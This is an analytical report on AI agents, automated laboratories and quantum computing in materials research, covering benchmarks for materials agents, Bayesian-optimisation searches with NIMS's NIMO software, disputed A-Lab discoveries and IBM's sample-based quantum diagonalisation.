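The harness seems to matter less than the model and the data. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol in two harnesses, and it passed 90.4% of the tasks in one and 91.5% in the other. *MatOS* (2026) describes a system of 194 tools and 386 written skills that a team at Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing built for materials research. With the same language model in each, MatOS solved 48 of 49 problems involving materials software, while the general coding agents Codex CLI and Claude Code solved 47 and 44. Of 42 problems in chemistry and materials, MatOS solved 25 and the other two solved 24 each.

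MatOS had a larger lead on open-ended research, scoring 19.46 against about 17.5 for the best rival using the same model, GPT-5.4. Both scores are low compared with the 34 given to one MatOS report that reproduced the main trend of a hidden study. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.4 with much stronger models.

Specialised checks can help too. *An LLM agent for end-to-end computational materials discovery* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes DREAMS, an agent for porous crystals that writes down what it expects before each step and then compares the result with that expectation. The researchers tested whether it could find faults they had hidden in batches of data without any error message. Its accuracy, averaged over faulty and sound batches, was 0.92, compared with 0.82 for a plain agent with the same tools.

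Both systems can also screen large numbers of structures. MatOS narrowed 30 million structures, many of them derived from Alexandria, to 97 candidate battery electrolytes, and DREAMS narrowed 64,071 structures to 11 candidates for capturing carbon dioxide. These selections rest on simulation and prediction, so the candidates still need laboratory testing.

### A special language model or a general one?

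Training a language model on scientific text used to clearly help. *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction using Machine Learning* (2026) reports that it improved the recognition of materials terms by 1–12% over BERT, an early general model, with the largest gains where labelled examples were scarce. Developers later built LLMs for chemistry and materials, including ChemDFM and LLaMat, which Van and colleagues list in their survey.

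General models have since closed much of the gap. In a test on aluminium alloys in *Materials Informatics* (2026), the specialized model SteelBERT had an average error of 34.45 megapascals, and the general model DeepSeek-R1 had 34.62 after seeing a few examples. *MatVerse* (2026) describes a newer specialized model that scored about 2 to 5 points higher than the model it was built from on three measures and a point lower on a fourth. On one of the tests it scored 63.6%, behind the general models Claude Opus 4.6 (65.8%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (74.0%).

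The best evidence for specialized models comes from Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *FrontierMat*. They wrote 330 multiple-choice questions about the results of real studies, many of them recent. They then further trained an open model, which uses only 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time, on about 11 billion tokens, mostly from 2.13 million materials papers. Its score rose from 36.7% to 55.4%, about level with GPT-6 Astra's 53.7%.

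Part of the gain may have come from better test-taking. Most questions have several correct options, and choosing even one wrong option scores zero. Four of the five general models chose all the right options plus wrong ones on 35–49% of these questions, while the specialized model did so on only 5%. The specialized model also had an advantage because composites are prominent in both its training papers and the questions. But it also improved by 8.6 and 14.0 points on two public benchmarks, so it had probably learned some materials science.

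The FrontierMat test also didn't allow tools, and the Bochum study had no specialized model. None of these studies compared a specialized and a general model with the same tools and private data, which is the comparison NIMS and IBM would need. Until someone does, a general model looks like the better starting point for a shared platform. It is already about as good as a specialized model at recalling materials science, and the platform can switch to a stronger general model when one comes out, whereas IBM would have to repeat the training to upgrade a specialized one. However, a company could run a small specialized model cheaply on its own computers and keep its data in-house.

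### What this means for NIMS's data and IBM's models

If a special LLM is needed, NIMS's databases would be less useful for training it than their size suggests, because language models learn mainly from text and these databases are mostly numbers. PoLyInfo, AtomWork-Adv and Kinzoku together have about 1.2 million property entries. At 100 tokens each, they would come to 120 million tokens, or about 1% of what the FrontierMat team used. The papers behind the databases and written advice from NIMS's researchers would be more useful. IBM would contribute much of the value, since it has already adapted LLMs to the field.

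If a general model is enough, NIMS's contribution becomes more important relative to IBM's. An agent could look up how long a particular steel lasted at a given temperature and stress, whereas the models tested by Dong and colleagues had to answer without looking up data. Alexandria is open to everyone, so a rival could copy most of the Bochum set-up, but it could not copy Kinzoku's creep tests.

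NIMS would have to prepare its data for this use. Pires and colleagues warn that an agent will misuse a tool's numbers and "repeat the mistake with confidence" unless the tool's description covers when they are wrong. For PoLyInfo, the description would need to cover how greatly a glass transition measured on heating can differ from one measured on cooling. The planned AtomWork-Adv API would be a convenient place to start. NIMS could also answer an agent's queries without handing over a whole database for training, which might make the licence easier to agree on. NIMS would still need rules about who sees the answers, because the company running the language model receives everything the agent retrieves.

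IBM's chemistry LLMs would matter less in this case, and FM4M would become one tool among many. It would be most useful for materials that aren't in any database, as the property model was for Sr₂ZnP₂. The Bochum group already has good models for crystals, so IBM's better opportunity is with molecules and, after more work, polymers. IBM could also charge for connecting the tools and keeping them running, whichever company's language model uses them.

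## How do automated laboratories work, and what has AI design produced?

The Bochum researchers didn't make any of the materials their agent proposed. An automated laboratory makes materials, and does so many times. A model predicts the result of each possible experiment, a rule picks one to run, a robot runs it, and the result updates the model. Researchers call this cycle a closed loop, and a self-driving laboratory is one that can keep it running without people.

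*NIMO Controller* (2026), which describes a NIMS control program, gives the simple example of matching a target colour by mixing three primary colours. The program starts with random mixtures, then fits a model to the results and uses it to choose mixtures that should come closer to the target. A search for a better liquid battery electrolyte works the same way, except that each test takes much longer and nobody knows how good the best result could be.

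### Choosing the next experiment

Experiments are expensive, so each one should either have a good chance of success or improve the model. Bayesian optimisation is the usual way to balance these two aims. It relies on a model, normally a Gaussian process, that gives a predicted value (the mean, μ) and an uncertainty (σ) for every untested candidate.

The Gaussian process assumes that similar candidates give similar results. Suppose it starts by predicting 5 for every candidate, with an uncertainty of 2, and the first test gives a result of 9. If a similar candidate has a correlation of 0.8 with the tested one, and the measurement is exact, its new prediction is

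μ = 5 + 0.8 × (9 − 5) = 8.2

and its new uncertainty is

σ = 2 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 1.2

For a very different candidate, with a correlation of 0.1, the prediction rises only to 5.4 and the uncertainty stays at almost 2.

A simple rule then scores each candidate as

score = μ + κσ

The researcher chooses κ (kappa), which sets how much the uncertainty counts. The table shows the scores of three candidates, with the winner in bold.

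| Candidate | Mean | Uncertainty | κ = 0 | κ = 1 | κ = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 1 | **10** | 11 | 13 |
| B | 9 | 3 | 9 | **12** | 18 |
| C | 7 | 4 | 7 | 11 | **19** |

With κ = 0, the rule picks the candidate with the best prediction, regardless of how uncertain that prediction is. With κ = 3, it picks the one with the most uncertain prediction. It picks B for any κ between 0.5 and 2. If κ is too low, the search can stay near its first good result, and if κ is too high, the laboratory wastes experiments on poor candidates.

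NIMS's software normally uses a different rule, expected improvement, which has no κ to choose. It works out how far a candidate would beat the best result so far, on average, counting any worse result as zero:

EI = (μ − b) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), with z = (μ − b)/σ

Here b is the best result so far, φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the area under the curve to the left of z. If b is 10, the scores are 0.40 for A, 0.76 for B and 0.52 for C, so the laboratory would test B next.

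### NIMO, the NIMS control software

NIMS calls its software NIMO. Its original name was NIMS-OS, for NIMS Orchestration System. One of its developers is Ryo Tamura, who sat on the government task force that planned Japan's AI hub for materials. Tamura, Yoshikawa and colleagues (2026), in *NIMO*, describe how a search works:

1. The researcher makes a table of every experiment the laboratory could run, with one row for each and a blank column for the result.
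2. NIMO picks one or more of the rows that have no result and writes them to a second file.
3. A robot or a person runs those experiments and enters the results in the table, and NIMO chooses again.

The two files are plain text, so almost any machine can be connected. NIMS connected a liquid dispenser without changing the old Visual Basic program that runs it.

Researchers can also build what they know into the table, by leaving out recipes whose ingredients don't add up to 100% or listing more temperatures in a range where small changes matter. Tamura and colleagues write that the AI therefore never proposes an infeasible experiment, which is true only if the person who made the table knew what was feasible. NIMO can't find a material that nobody listed, although one of its methods can make mixtures in between the listed ones.

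NIMO has twelve methods for choosing experiments, because researchers don't always want the highest value of one property. One method looks for materials whose properties fall within a given range, and another maps the conditions under which a material changes form. A third handles batches in which every sample must share an oven temperature. Another uses an LLM to choose, which helps when results are words, such as the name of a crystal structure. For ordinary numerical goals, Tamura and colleagues still recommend Bayesian optimisation.

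This suggests a sensible division of work for NIMS and IBM, in which an agent would read the literature and help write the table, and NIMO would choose the experiments. NIMO Controller already lets agents call the software through MCP, the format the Bochum group used for its tools.

### A battery search with 384 experiments

Tamura, Tsuda and Matsuda (2023), in *NIMS-OS*, tested an early version on electrolytes, the liquids that carry charged atoms between a battery's electrodes. They looked for additives that improve a lithium-metal electrode, choosing five at a time from 16, which gives 4,368 combinations.

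A robot mixed the liquids and tested 32 small cells in parallel every two hours. It charged each cell once and measured how long the cell could then supply a steady current, up to 1,800 seconds. The program chose the first 32 combinations at random and the other 352 by Bayesian optimisation. In one stretch, the system ran for ten hours without human help.

The best electrolyte, found in the seventh of the 12 rounds, lasted 1,439 seconds, or 80% of the maximum. Nine of the ten best electrolytes contained fluoroethylene carbonate, vinylene carbonate or both, compared with 54% of all possible combinations. Battery chemists already knew that these two compounds help lithium-metal electrodes, so this is good evidence that the search was learning real chemistry. But a specialist would have guessed most of what it found.

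Tamura and colleagues write in their 2026 paper that this search identified the optimal composition. The robot had tested fewer than one in 11 combinations, so a better one may be among the 3,984 it did not test.

The study also did not compare the model with a random search of the same length, so it is hard to judge how much the model helped. A random search of 384 combinations would have about a 98% chance of finding at least one of the best 1%. Bayesian optimisation would have to find a better combination than that, or find one as good sooner, to justify the extra complexity.

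### A magnetic alloy in 18 cycles

A later NIMS experiment is more impressive, although people played a larger part in it. *Autonomous closed-loop exploration of composition-spread films for the anomalous Hall effect* (Toyama, Tamura and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for a magnetic sensor alloy with the largest possible anomalous Hall effect. This effect is a voltage that appears at right angles to a current flowing through a magnetic material. Each alloy contained iron, cobalt and nickel, plus two of three heavy metals (tantalum, tungsten and iridium). There were 18,594 candidates.

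The team tested 13 compositions at a time. A machine deposited a thin film on a chip 10 mm square, gradually varying the proportions of two elements from one side to the other. A laser then cut the film into 13 devices. A full cycle took three to four hours.

NIMO therefore had to choose both a composition and which two elements to vary. It first picked the composition with the highest expected improvement. Then, for each possible pair of elements, it averaged the scores of the 13 mixtures that varying the pair would give, and chose the pair with the highest average.

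| Cycles | Method | Heavy metals | Best result (µΩ cm) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–3 | random choice | all three pairs | 7.9 |
| 4–8 | Bayesian optimisation | tungsten and iridium | no higher than 7.9 |
| 9–14 | the same, after the team removed tungsten–iridium alloys | tantalum and iridium | 10.9 |
| 15–18 | the same, with only tantalum–tungsten alloys left | tantalum and tungsten | below 3 |

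The best alloy, found in cycle 11, beat the best random result by 38%. The team's target was 10, about the level of an iron–tin film with one of the largest effects known in magnetic films deposited at room temperature. They had passed it by the end of cycle 11, after measuring 143 compositions, equal to about 0.8% of the number in the table. They eventually tested 234.

But a lucky result in cycle 3 kept the program on tungsten–iridium alloys for five cycles without any improvement. The researchers decided that this was a dead end and took the decisive step of deleting the remaining tungsten–iridium rows. The program tried tantalum and iridium again only after that. A rule that gave more weight to uncertainty might have led it to switch sooner. People also carried the samples between machines, so "autonomous" in the paper's title describes the choice of experiments better than the laboratory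 work.

The 38% also somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because the guided stage covered 195 compositions and the random stage 39, which gave the guided stage five times as many chances to find a good one.

Toyama and colleagues argue that the search was efficient because the model explained 94% of the variation in test data. But adjacent devices on a film have nearly the same composition, so if the team split the 234 results at random, most test devices had a close neighbour in the training data. This is the same leakage problem that affects PoLyInfo. Keeping whole films out of the training data and testing on those would have been a harder test.

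### More robots, and a shared laboratory

In other battery research, a NIMS team built a robot that prepares and tests electrolytes more than 100 times as fast as people can, according to NIMS's *Data-driven robotic experiments accelerate discovery of multi-component electrolyte* (2022). The team examined over 10,000 candidates and found a mixture that extends the life of lithium–air batteries, which could store two to five times as much energy as lithium-ion batteries of the same weight. A later robot assembled more than 80 complete cells a day, about ten times as many as people do.

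In the July release, NIMS calls its work on autonomous experiments world-leading. Its researchers and their partners have connected NIMO to at least six systems, including a small production line for fuel-cell parts and a robot that studies the rings left by drying droplets. This range of uses is wide, but it doesn't show how NIMS compares with other institutes, and most of the published searches lack a proper baseline.

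Most of the six work with liquids or thin films. Powders are harder for robots to handle, and many ceramics and battery materials start as powders. In November 2026, AIST announced a robot for solid-state battery materials that weighs powders, grinds them together until they react, and stores the product. It can process up to ten samples in a row from one command.

Laboratories could also learn from one another. NIMS's *Multiple Autonomous AI Systems Spontaneously Collaborate to Advance Materials Research* (2025) describes three search programs, each trying to improve a different property. The programs exchanged the trends they had learned but not their data, and all three searches became faster. This approach could suit companies that want to keep their results secret, but the team has so far shown it only in simulation.

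Neither NIMS nor IBM is listed as a participant in the largest Japanese project of this kind. The National Institutes of Natural Sciences (2026), in *Building iLIS, One of Japan's Largest Smart Cloud Labs, in Okazaki*, announced a shared automated laboratory for chemistry, materials and the life sciences. It will cover about 11,600 square metres and cost about ¥9.5 billion over four years, close to the ¥10 billion opening budget for materials in the Cabinet Office's slides. It is due to open fully to researchers across Japan in fiscal 2028, two years before the government's materials panel wants its own new infrastructure to start operating.

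Researchers will be able to book experiments at iLIS and run them remotely. Each sample will keep the same identification number on every instrument, which should make the data easier to combine than files from many separate laboratories. The electronics company NEC is developing the control system. NIMO already works inside another group's control software, so NIMS could probably offer NIMO's search methods to iLIS as well.

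### IBM's three cases

NIMS searched among recipes that people had listed, while IBM's best-known projects used AI to invent molecules. Takeda presented three of these projects to the Cabinet Office's panel in December 2025 as uses of IBM Material DX, although the research came years before the service. The three projects reached very different stages.

| Project | Designed | Made | Tested | Commercial use |
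| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photoacid generator | about 3,000 structures | yes, number not given | yes, results not given | none reported |
| Antimicrobial peptides | about 90,000 sequences | 20 | 20, of which 2 succeeded | none reported |
| Carbon-capture membranes | 784 building blocks | none | 3, in simulation | none reported |

Photoacid generators release acid when light hits them. Chip makers use them in photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings that carry a circuit's pattern onto silicon. IBM wanted one that would do less harm to the environment. Its software collected data from US patents, filled in missing properties with a fast approximate model, and generated new structures. IBM's automated chemistry laboratory, RoboRXN, then made and tested molecules.

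Takeda told the panel that the software took seven seconds per structure, so 3,000 would take less than six hours. The whole project took about half a year, so removing the design time would barely have shortened it. This case matters most for Japan's materials industry, which sells many of the world's photoresists, but it also has the least public detail on how well the new molecule works.

**Antimicrobial peptides** are short chains of amino acids that kill bacteria. The team behind this project had a problem that NIMS would recognise, with many examples but few labels. Databases held about 1.7 million short peptides, but only about 9,000 had labels as antimicrobial. Das, Sercu and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Antimicrobial Discovery with Controllable Deep Generative Models and Molecular Dynamics*, solved it in much the same way as IBM's later foundation models:

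1. They trained a model on peptides of all kinds to compress each one into a vector and rebuild it.
2. They used the labelled peptides to train a classifier that judges from the vector whether a peptide is antimicrobial. It was right 87.4% of the time, almost as often as a classifier that read the full sequence (88.0%).
3. They drew new vectors at random, kept those the classifier favoured, and turned them back into peptides.
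4. They screened about 90,000 of these with further classifiers and with simulations of how peptides interact with a cell membrane.

The team then made and tested 20 peptides in 48 days. Two worked against a wide range of bacteria, including a strain of *Klebsiella pneumoniae* that resists several drugs. Both had low toxicity in blood cells and animals, and *E. coli* developed resistance to them more slowly than to the antibiotic imipenem.

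This is the strongest of IBM's three cases because the molecules exist and worked as intended. Two successes in 20 is a rate of 10%, but with such a small sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 32%.

Takeda's slide compares this 10% with a success rate of under 1% for conventional methods. The slide doesn't define success, but Das and colleagues use the 1% figure for drug development as a whole, which takes more than ten years and costs $2–3 billion per drug. Their two peptides had passed only the early tests, and the team describes both as promising candidates that deserve further investigation.

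Giro, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *AI powered, automated discovery of polymer membranes for carbon capture*, used AI to design polymers for membranes that would filter carbon dioxide from power-station exhaust. They started with 1,169 known polymers. Good laboratory data were scarce, so they calculated each polymer's properties from its structure. They trained a model on the results, then ran it in reverse to generate 784 new repeating units with the properties they wanted.

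They then simulated carbon dioxide passing through membranes made from three of these. The results agreed with the model's predictions, within fairly wide margins of error. They call this "physical validation", but they did not make any of the polymers. The simulated membranes were 6 nanometres thick, whereas real ones are usually micrometres thick.

Takeda, one of the paper's authors, told the panel that the designed polymers combine high permeability with high selectivity. Permeability is how easily carbon dioxide gets through, and selectivity is how well the membrane holds back other gases. The 2022 paper set targets for permeability and two measures of heat resistance. It left selectivity for future work, although a membrane needs it to separate gases.

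NIMS could improve this project. PoLyInfo has tens of thousands of measured values for one of the three target properties, the glass transition temperature. NIMS's partners could also make real membranes from a few of the 784 candidates, which would be more informative than running many more simulations.

### A-Lab and the dispute over new compounds

The best-known automated laboratory for solid materials is A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. *AI agents for solid electrolytes* describes it as a closed loop of computation, text mining, robotic synthesis and automated analysis. In November 2023, Nathan Szymanski and colleagues reported in the journal Nature that A-Lab had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 it attempted.

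A-Lab's targets came from databases of calculated crystal structures. Its software proposed recipes based on published ones. Robots then mixed powders, heated them and took X-ray patterns of the products, and AI compared each pattern with the one expected for the target. If too little of the target had formed, the system tried another recipe.

In 2024, a group of chemists led by Leslie Schoop at Princeton and Robert Palgrave at University College London examined each of A-Lab's products and concluded that none was a new material. They had two main objections. The automatic analysis of the X-ray patterns was often poor, so some samples probably weren't what A-Lab had identified. The predictions also ignored disorder, the random mixing of elements that would probably have spoiled the Bochum agent's first choice, SrSnS₂. They found that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably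 known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds.

The Berkeley team accepted that a human expert could analyse the patterns better, but defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do. That defence is partly right, because A-Lab did run for 17 days and make many compounds with little help, which is useful even if the compounds were already known. But the headline claim was that they were new, and the critics' case against that claim is convincing.

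MatterGen, a Microsoft model that generates crystals with chosen properties, had the same problem in 2025. The team asked for a crystal with a bulk modulus (resistance to compression) of 200 gigapascals. Chemists in Shenzhen made one of the proposed crystals, a tantalum–chromium oxide, and measured 169, a good result that was within 16% of the target. However, the two metals shared positions in the real sample, and a critic later identified it as a disordered compound that chemists had reported decades earlier.

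Van and colleagues credit GNoME, a Google DeepMind model, with discovering more than 2.2 million new stable materials. These are mostly computational predictions that a crystal would be stable, and chemists have made only a tiny fraction of them.

The NIMS alloy of 2025 does well by this standard because the main claim about it is a measured property, which another laboratory can check by making the same film. That claim would still hold even if someone had made a similar alloy before. For a shared platform, NIMS and IBM would do well to count the materials that meet a measured target and let specialists judge whether they are new.

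### From a sample to a product

A sample can meet its target and still be useless in practice. The cells in the NIMS electrolyte search held 0.05 milliampere-hours, about a hundred-thousandth of the charge in a phone battery. The robot charged and discharged them once, but a phone battery has to last hundreds of charges, and an additive that helps on the first charge may break down by the hundredth.

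Price can also rule out a good material. The best alloy from the Hall-effect search is about 29% iridium by weight, and iridium is one of the rarest metals. Its rarity hardly matters in a sensor film 30 nanometres thick, but it would make a solid part very expensive. The search did not penalize iridium because the only goal was a large Hall effect.

Researchers can add some of these requirements to the search. NIMO can optimise up to three properties at once, and researchers can delete toxic or costly candidates from the table beforehand. Others are harder to include. Van and colleagues list cost, scale, toxicity and ease of manufacture among the problems that AI has yet to solve in planning materials processes.

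Durability is especially difficult for a closed loop, which can update its model only when a result comes back. The Hall-effect search could do this every few hours, but some of the creep tests in Kinzoku ran for years. A loop that waited for such tests would get almost no data within a researcher's career. It would need a quick test that reliably predicts the result of the slow one, and NIMS's long records are one of the few ways to check such a test.

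Producing the material in larger quantities causes further problems. A powder that heats evenly in a small crucible may heat unevenly in a one-tonne batch, which changes its structure and therefore its properties. Factory raw materials also contain impurities not found in laboratory supplies. Customers then run their own trials, and a chip maker has good reason to be slow to replace a photoresist that already works.

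These later stages limit how much a faster search can achieve. Suppose a material takes 20 years to reach the market and the first three go on finding it. If automated laboratories did that part ten times as fast, the total would fall to

3/10 + 17 = 17.3 years

which is a saving of less than 14%. The panel's target of tenfold faster development would need similar gains in everything that follows.

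NIMS has started on this with the fuel-cell line connected to NIMO. The line spreads a catalyst ink on a sheet, dries it with hot air and checks the quality of the film, so the software can search for better production settings as well as better ingredients. Tamura and colleagues don't report how much this has improved the process. If the approach works, extending it to other materials would probably help meet the panel's target more than generating candidates faster would.

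## Can quantum computers help materials research yet?

Quantum computers can now calculate energies for small pieces of real materials, but nobody has yet shown one doing this better than the best method on an ordinary ("classical") computer. In the memorandum, NIMS and IBM promise only to explore whether quantum computing can help.

Quantum computers are worth exploring for materials research on theoretical grounds. Electrons and qubits both follow quantum mechanics, so a few dozen qubits can represent a mixture of electron arrangements that would fill an ordinary computer's memory. Extracting the useful part of that mixture is difficult.

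### Why electrons are hard to compute exactly

Chemists usually avoid storing a wavefunction on a grid of points by choosing a limited number of orbitals, the patterns in which electrons can spread around the atoms. Each orbital has two places for electrons, one for spin up and one for spin down. A configuration lists which of these places are full.

For N electrons in M orbitals, half of them spin-up and half spin-down, the number of configurations is

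C(M, N/2)²

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k orbitals out of M. With 10 electrons in 10 orbitals, there are 252 ways to place the five spin-up electrons and 252 ways to place the five spin-down ones, which gives 63,504 configurations. With 20 electrons in 20 orbitals, there are 184,756² configurations, or about 34 billion. Doubling the size of the problem makes the list more than 500,000 times as long.

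Electrons repel one another, so the best place for each one depends on where the others are. A single configuration can't express this. The exact wavefunction is a weighted mixture of all the configurations, and an exact solution needs every weight. *Critical Limitations in Quantum-Selected Configuration Interaction Methods* (Reinholdt, Ziems and colleagues, 2025) mentions a calculation on propane, an 11-atom molecule, that had 1.3 trillion configurations and ran on 256 nodes of a supercomputer. A newer technique has handled more than a quadrillion configurations.

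A quantum computer needs two qubits per orbital, one for each spin, so 40 qubits could hold all 34 billion weights at once. But a measurement returns only one configuration, with a probability equal to the square of its weight, and destroys the mixture.

### Which materials need more than DFT

Most materials can be modelled without calculating all those weights. One configuration often dominates, and DFT then usually gives good structures and energies with a tiny fraction of the computation. This is true of most plastics, salts and common semiconductors, although DFT is less reliable for band gaps.

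Even where DFT falls short, the next step may be another classical method. *Quantum Computations on Fusion Blanket Molten Salts* (Das, Pinheiro Dos Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work on molten table salt that used DFT to estimate free energy, which determines how substances dissolve and react. The estimates were off by about 10%, but the researchers reduced the error to under 1% by applying MP2, a more accurate classical method, to small clusters of atoms and using the results to correct the estimates.

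DFT is least reliable when many configurations have similar weights, a situation physicists call strong correlation. Shirakawa, Robledo-Moreno and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-loop calculations of electronic structure*, give the example of iron–sulfur clusters, small groups of atoms essential to many enzymes. The iron atoms' outer "3d" orbitals are partly full and have nearly the same energy, so the electrons can be arranged in many ways with similar energies. Breaking the triple bond of a nitrogen molecule causes a similar problem.

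Some of the materials NIMS studies are strongly correlated. Its bismuth-based superconductor is a copper oxide, and the common versions of DFT wrongly predict that the parent compounds of such superconductors are metals. Some magnets and catalysts are also strongly correlated. But most of the polymers in PoLyInfo aren't, and the steels in Kinzoku fail because their grains change over years, far beyond the scale of any exact calculation on electrons. Even a perfect quantum computer would therefore help with only part of what NIMS studies.

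### How IBM's method works

IBM's main method for chemistry is sample-based quantum diagonalisation (SQD). The quantum computer only suggests configurations, and a classical computer does the rest. Robledo-Moreno, Motta and colleagues (2024), in *Chemistry Beyond Exact Solutions on a Quantum-Centric Supercomputer*, describe the steps:

1. Prepare a state. A classical program finds an approximate answer, and the team converts it into settings for a quantum circuit. A qubit that reads 1 stands for a full place and one that reads 0 for an empty place.
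2. Measure all the qubits. The result is a string of ones and zeros, which is one configuration. The team runs the same circuit up to three million times.
3. Repair the configurations that have the wrong number of electrons.
4. Solve the problem on a classical computer, using only the configurations collected so far.
5. Use the solution to improve the repairs, and repeat from step 3 until the answer settles.

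The repairs are necessary because the hardware makes so many errors. The largest circuit in the 2024 experiments had about 3,590 operations on pairs of qubits, and each operation typically succeeded 99.77% of the time. At that rate, only about one run in 4,000 would have avoided this kind of error (0.9977^3,590 ≈ 0.00026). Reinholdt and colleagues note that in an experiment on a smaller iron–sulfur cluster, only 0.44% of the samples had the right number of electrons.

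The repair uses how full each orbital was, on average, in the previous solution. Suppose five orbitals should hold three spin-up electrons, and their averages are 0.98, 0.95, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.07. A measurement of `11110` has one electron too many. The first orbital's reading of 1 is only 0.02 from its average, but the fourth's is 0.60 from its average. The software chooses which orbital to empty at random but favours the largest gap, so it will most likely empty the fourth and get `11100`.

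To keep the error below 0.01 hartree (about 0.27 electronvolts) in a simulation of nitrogen, about 20% of the samples had to carry a real signal if they weren't repaired, but only about 2% if they were. However, a repaired configuration comes partly from the quantum computer and partly from a classical guess, so it is hard to know which is responsible for the result.

### Why the energy is an upper bound

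Step 4 is an eigenvalue problem. If S is the set of configurations collected, the computer looks for the weights c and the lowest energy E that satisfy

Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ cⱼ = E cᵢ, for every i in S, summing over every j in S

Here Hᵢᵢ is the energy of configuration i on its own, and Hᵢⱼ is the strength with which configurations i and j mix.

Take a made-up system with only three configurations. Their energies are 0, 2 and 4, and the first mixes with each of the others with strength −1. The answer depends on which ones the computer has:

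| Configurations in S | Lowest energy |
| --- | --- |
| first only | 0 |
| first and third | −0.236 |
| first and second | −0.414 |
| all three | −0.602 |

The exact energy is the lowest that any choice of weights can give. Leaving out a configuration sets its weight to zero, so the lowest energy that the remaining choices can give can't be below the exact energy. SQD therefore gives an upper bound on the exact energy for the chosen orbitals.

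If two methods give upper bounds on the energy for the same orbitals, the lower one is closer to the exact energy, even if nobody knows what that is. However, chemists usually care about the difference between two energies, such as those before and after a reaction, and the difference between two upper bounds can be higher or lower than the true difference.

The table also shows that the choice of configurations matters. If only two can be kept, including the second is much better than including the third. SQD is useful only if a quantum computer makes this choice better than a classical program would.

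### The objection from classical selection

Chemists have had classical programs for choosing configurations for decades. Unlike SQD, these search step by step, as *From Promise to Practice* (2025) explains. One of the best is heat-bath configuration interaction. It starts with one or a few configurations and solves the reduced problem. It then adds any new configuration i for which

|Hᵢⱼ cⱼ| > ε

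for at least one configuration j that it already has. It therefore looks for configurations that mix strongly with important ones. A smaller ε lets in more of them.

Reinholdt and colleagues compared this program with an ideal version of SQD. They simulated measurements from an error-free quantum computer that had somehow prepared the exact wavefunction. SQD still did worse overall, for two reasons.

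The first is repetition. To find a configuration with a probability of one in a million, the computer needs about a million samples, and nearly all of them repeat configurations it already has. For nitrogen, a million samples gave about 15,000 different configurations, and a hundred times as many samples gave only 12 times as many. The team estimated that reducing the error to a millionth of a hartree would require 4 × 10¹⁴ samples. At the 2024 experiments' rate of about 1,000 samples a second, collecting them would take more than 12,000 years.

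The second reason is that sampling can pick too many unimportant configurations. In the iron–sulfur cluster [2Fe–2S], many configurations have similar probabilities, so repetition is much less of a problem. But SQD needed 50,551 configurations to get the error below 0.1 hartree, compared with 4,260 for the classical program. A longer list makes step 4 take more computation.

That comparison depends on the classical program's starting guess about the spins on the two iron atoms. The figure of 4,260 comes from a run that began with a chemist's sensible guess. When the classical program began with a bad guess, SQD had the better list up to about 10,000 configurations, and the classical program had the better one beyond that. An error of 0.1 hartree is also about 60 times what chemists usually accept.

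Reinholdt and colleagues then tried changing the probabilities. Making rare configurations more likely almost eliminated repetition in nitrogen, but SQD needed about twice as many configurations for the same accuracy. Making common ones more likely produced a very efficient list, but new configurations almost stopped appearing. They saw much the same pattern in 29 other systems, so it probably isn't peculiar to the first two.

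### Replies to the objection

Quantum computers are getting faster, but they may still be slower than a classical program for ammonia. IBM (2026) says its current Nighthawk chip takes up to 100,000 samples a second, a hundred times the 2024 rate. Reinholdt and colleagues found that ammonia could need a billion samples for an error of 0.001 hartree, which would take just under three hours at Nighthawk's top speed. The classical program took about 15 minutes on one processor core.

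SQD looks more competitive on speed for larger molecules. In chains of lithium hydride, sampling time grew more slowly with length than the classical program's running time. For a strongly correlated chain of five units, SQD was 19 times slower than the classical program at 1,000 samples a second, but would have been five times faster at a million. Nighthawk's speed is between these two rates. The lithium hydride result is the paper's most encouraging for IBM, but it assumes a noiseless machine and a perfect starting state.

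Another approach is to reduce the repetition directly. In *Sample-Based Quantum Diagonalization with Amplitude Amplification*, Stockinger, Nützel and Hartmann (2026) propose extra quantum operations that make configurations less likely to be sampled again. They assess the idea on real molecules, but for early fault-tolerant machines, which would correct their own errors, so it doesn't solve the problem on today's chips.

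As Robledo-Moreno and colleagues had also argued, a circuit doesn't have to reproduce the exact probabilities, as long as it finds the right configurations. Reinholdt and colleagues accept that a better circuit may exist. A circuit that sampled only the million most important configurations, with equal probability, would find nearly all of them in roughly 28 million samples. But designing it would probably require already knowing those configurations, and finding them is the problem SQD is supposed to solve.

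### The iron–sulfur results

IBM and the Japanese research institute RIKEN have run the largest SQD calculations, using IBM's Heron chips and RIKEN's supercomputer Fugaku. The table compares these calculations with the best classical results the teams cite. Density-matrix renormalisation group (DMRG) is a classical method that compresses the wavefunction. Energies are in hartrees.

| System | Qubits | Electrons and orbitals | Quantum energy | Classical energy | Gap |
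| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| [4Fe–4S], 2024 | 77 | 54 in 36 | −326.635 | −327.239 (DMRG) | 0.604 |
| [4Fe–4S], 2025 | 77 | 54 in 36 | −326.912 | −327.239 (DMRG) | 0.327 |
| [2Fe–2S], 2025 | 77 | 50 in 36 | −5048.932 | −5049.217 (DMRG) | 0.285 |

The usual target, "chemical accuracy", is an error of about 0.0016 hartree, or 1 kilocalorie per mole (kcal/mol). The gap for [4Fe–4S] in 2025 was about 200 times that. Robledo-Moreno and colleagues had said in 2024 that their energies for this cluster were worse than those from other classical methods. They did better with 58 qubits on nitrogen, coming within a few hundredths of a hartree of the heat-bath program at every bond length.

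In the 2025 calculation, Shirakawa and colleagues joined a Heron chip to as many as 152,064 nodes of Fugaku, nearly the whole machine. After each round, software adjusted the settings of the quantum circuit to look for a lower energy. The team used two groups of settings so that the quantum chip could measure one while Fugaku solved the other, and neither had to wait long. The largest problem included 10 billion of almost 9 quadrillion possible configurations, and Fugaku took 15–20 minutes to solve it each time.

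The new method nearly halved the gap to DMRG, but it's hard to tell how much the quantum chip contributed. The team also used 100 times as many configurations as in 2024, kept the best ones from round to round, and adjusted the orbitals. All three changes would help a classical method too.

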